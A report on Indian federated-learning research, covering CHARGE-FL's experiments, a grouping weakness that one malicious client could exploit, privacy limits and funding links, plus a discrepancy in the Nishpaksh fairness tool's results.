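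The tests used CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They ran for 150 rounds with 30 clients and, in most runs, noise as strong as the signal. CHARGE-FL took about 30% less time than COTAF on average. It also kept working when the noise was about three times as strong as the signal, while COTAF failed. With 20% stragglers, its accuracy dropped slightly because noise has a larger effect on the average of a small group. The proof that training converges assumes a simple bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks like the one tested do not have.

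The grouping would be risky if clients could be malicious. Suppose 24 clients finish five steps and six finish two. Each group counts for half of the result, so each slow client has four times the influence of a fast one. An attacker that pretended to be the only slow client would control half of the result. If the other 29 clients sent 1 and the attacker sent −1, the two groups would cancel out and the model would not change.

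As with secure aggregation, the server can't run Krum on the sum it receives, but the channel doesn't guarantee privacy. In the version of CHARGE-FL where groups transmit separately, a client alone in its group sends the server its own update, obscured only by noise.

Nazreen Shah, a doctoral student in Prasad's group and a co-author of CHARGE-FL, lists three other federated learning papers from 2025. Their titles refer to learning tasks in sequence, personalised models and over-the-air training, but not to malicious clients or secure aggregation.

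### Who funded the work

FORTA's subject, date and home institution make a link to the IndiaAI project plausible. But Shahul and Harshan took the idea of pooling many checks to locate attackers from a paper that Harshan wrote with R. Borah for a mid-2024 conference, before the government announced the project. The investigator at IIT Delhi could also be Sandeep Kumar, who works in the same department as Harshan and whose interests include federated learning, according to IIT Delhi's staff page *Group*. The lack of an acknowledgement is weak evidence against a link, since short conference papers sometimes leave out funders.

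In another paper, *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) thank IndiaAI for funding their fairness-auditing tool. The tool applies TEC's fairness standard through a questionnaire, a choice of fairness measures and a final score. It belongs to IIIT Delhi and TEC's fairness project, so the paper is an output of that grant, not the privacy one.

Prakash and colleagues tried it on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among American defendants, using one model built to be fair and two built to be biased. They report that the fair model came closest to equal treatment. However, in their table, the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions is 0.187 for the fair model and 0.106 for the model with racial bias.

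The main text of CHARGE-FL has no funding acknowledgement. The *Projects* page of Prasad's group, IntelliCom Lab, lists a MeitY project called "On Secure Federated Learning", which readers could mistake for the IndiaAI one. It is probably an older grant, because two of its four listed members, Ayush Madhan-Sohini and Divin Dominic, published on over-the-air federated learning with Prasad in 2023, well before the ministry selected any responsible-AI projects. Another member, Zubair Shaban, is a lead author of CHARGE-FL, so MeitY may have supported that research through the older grant.
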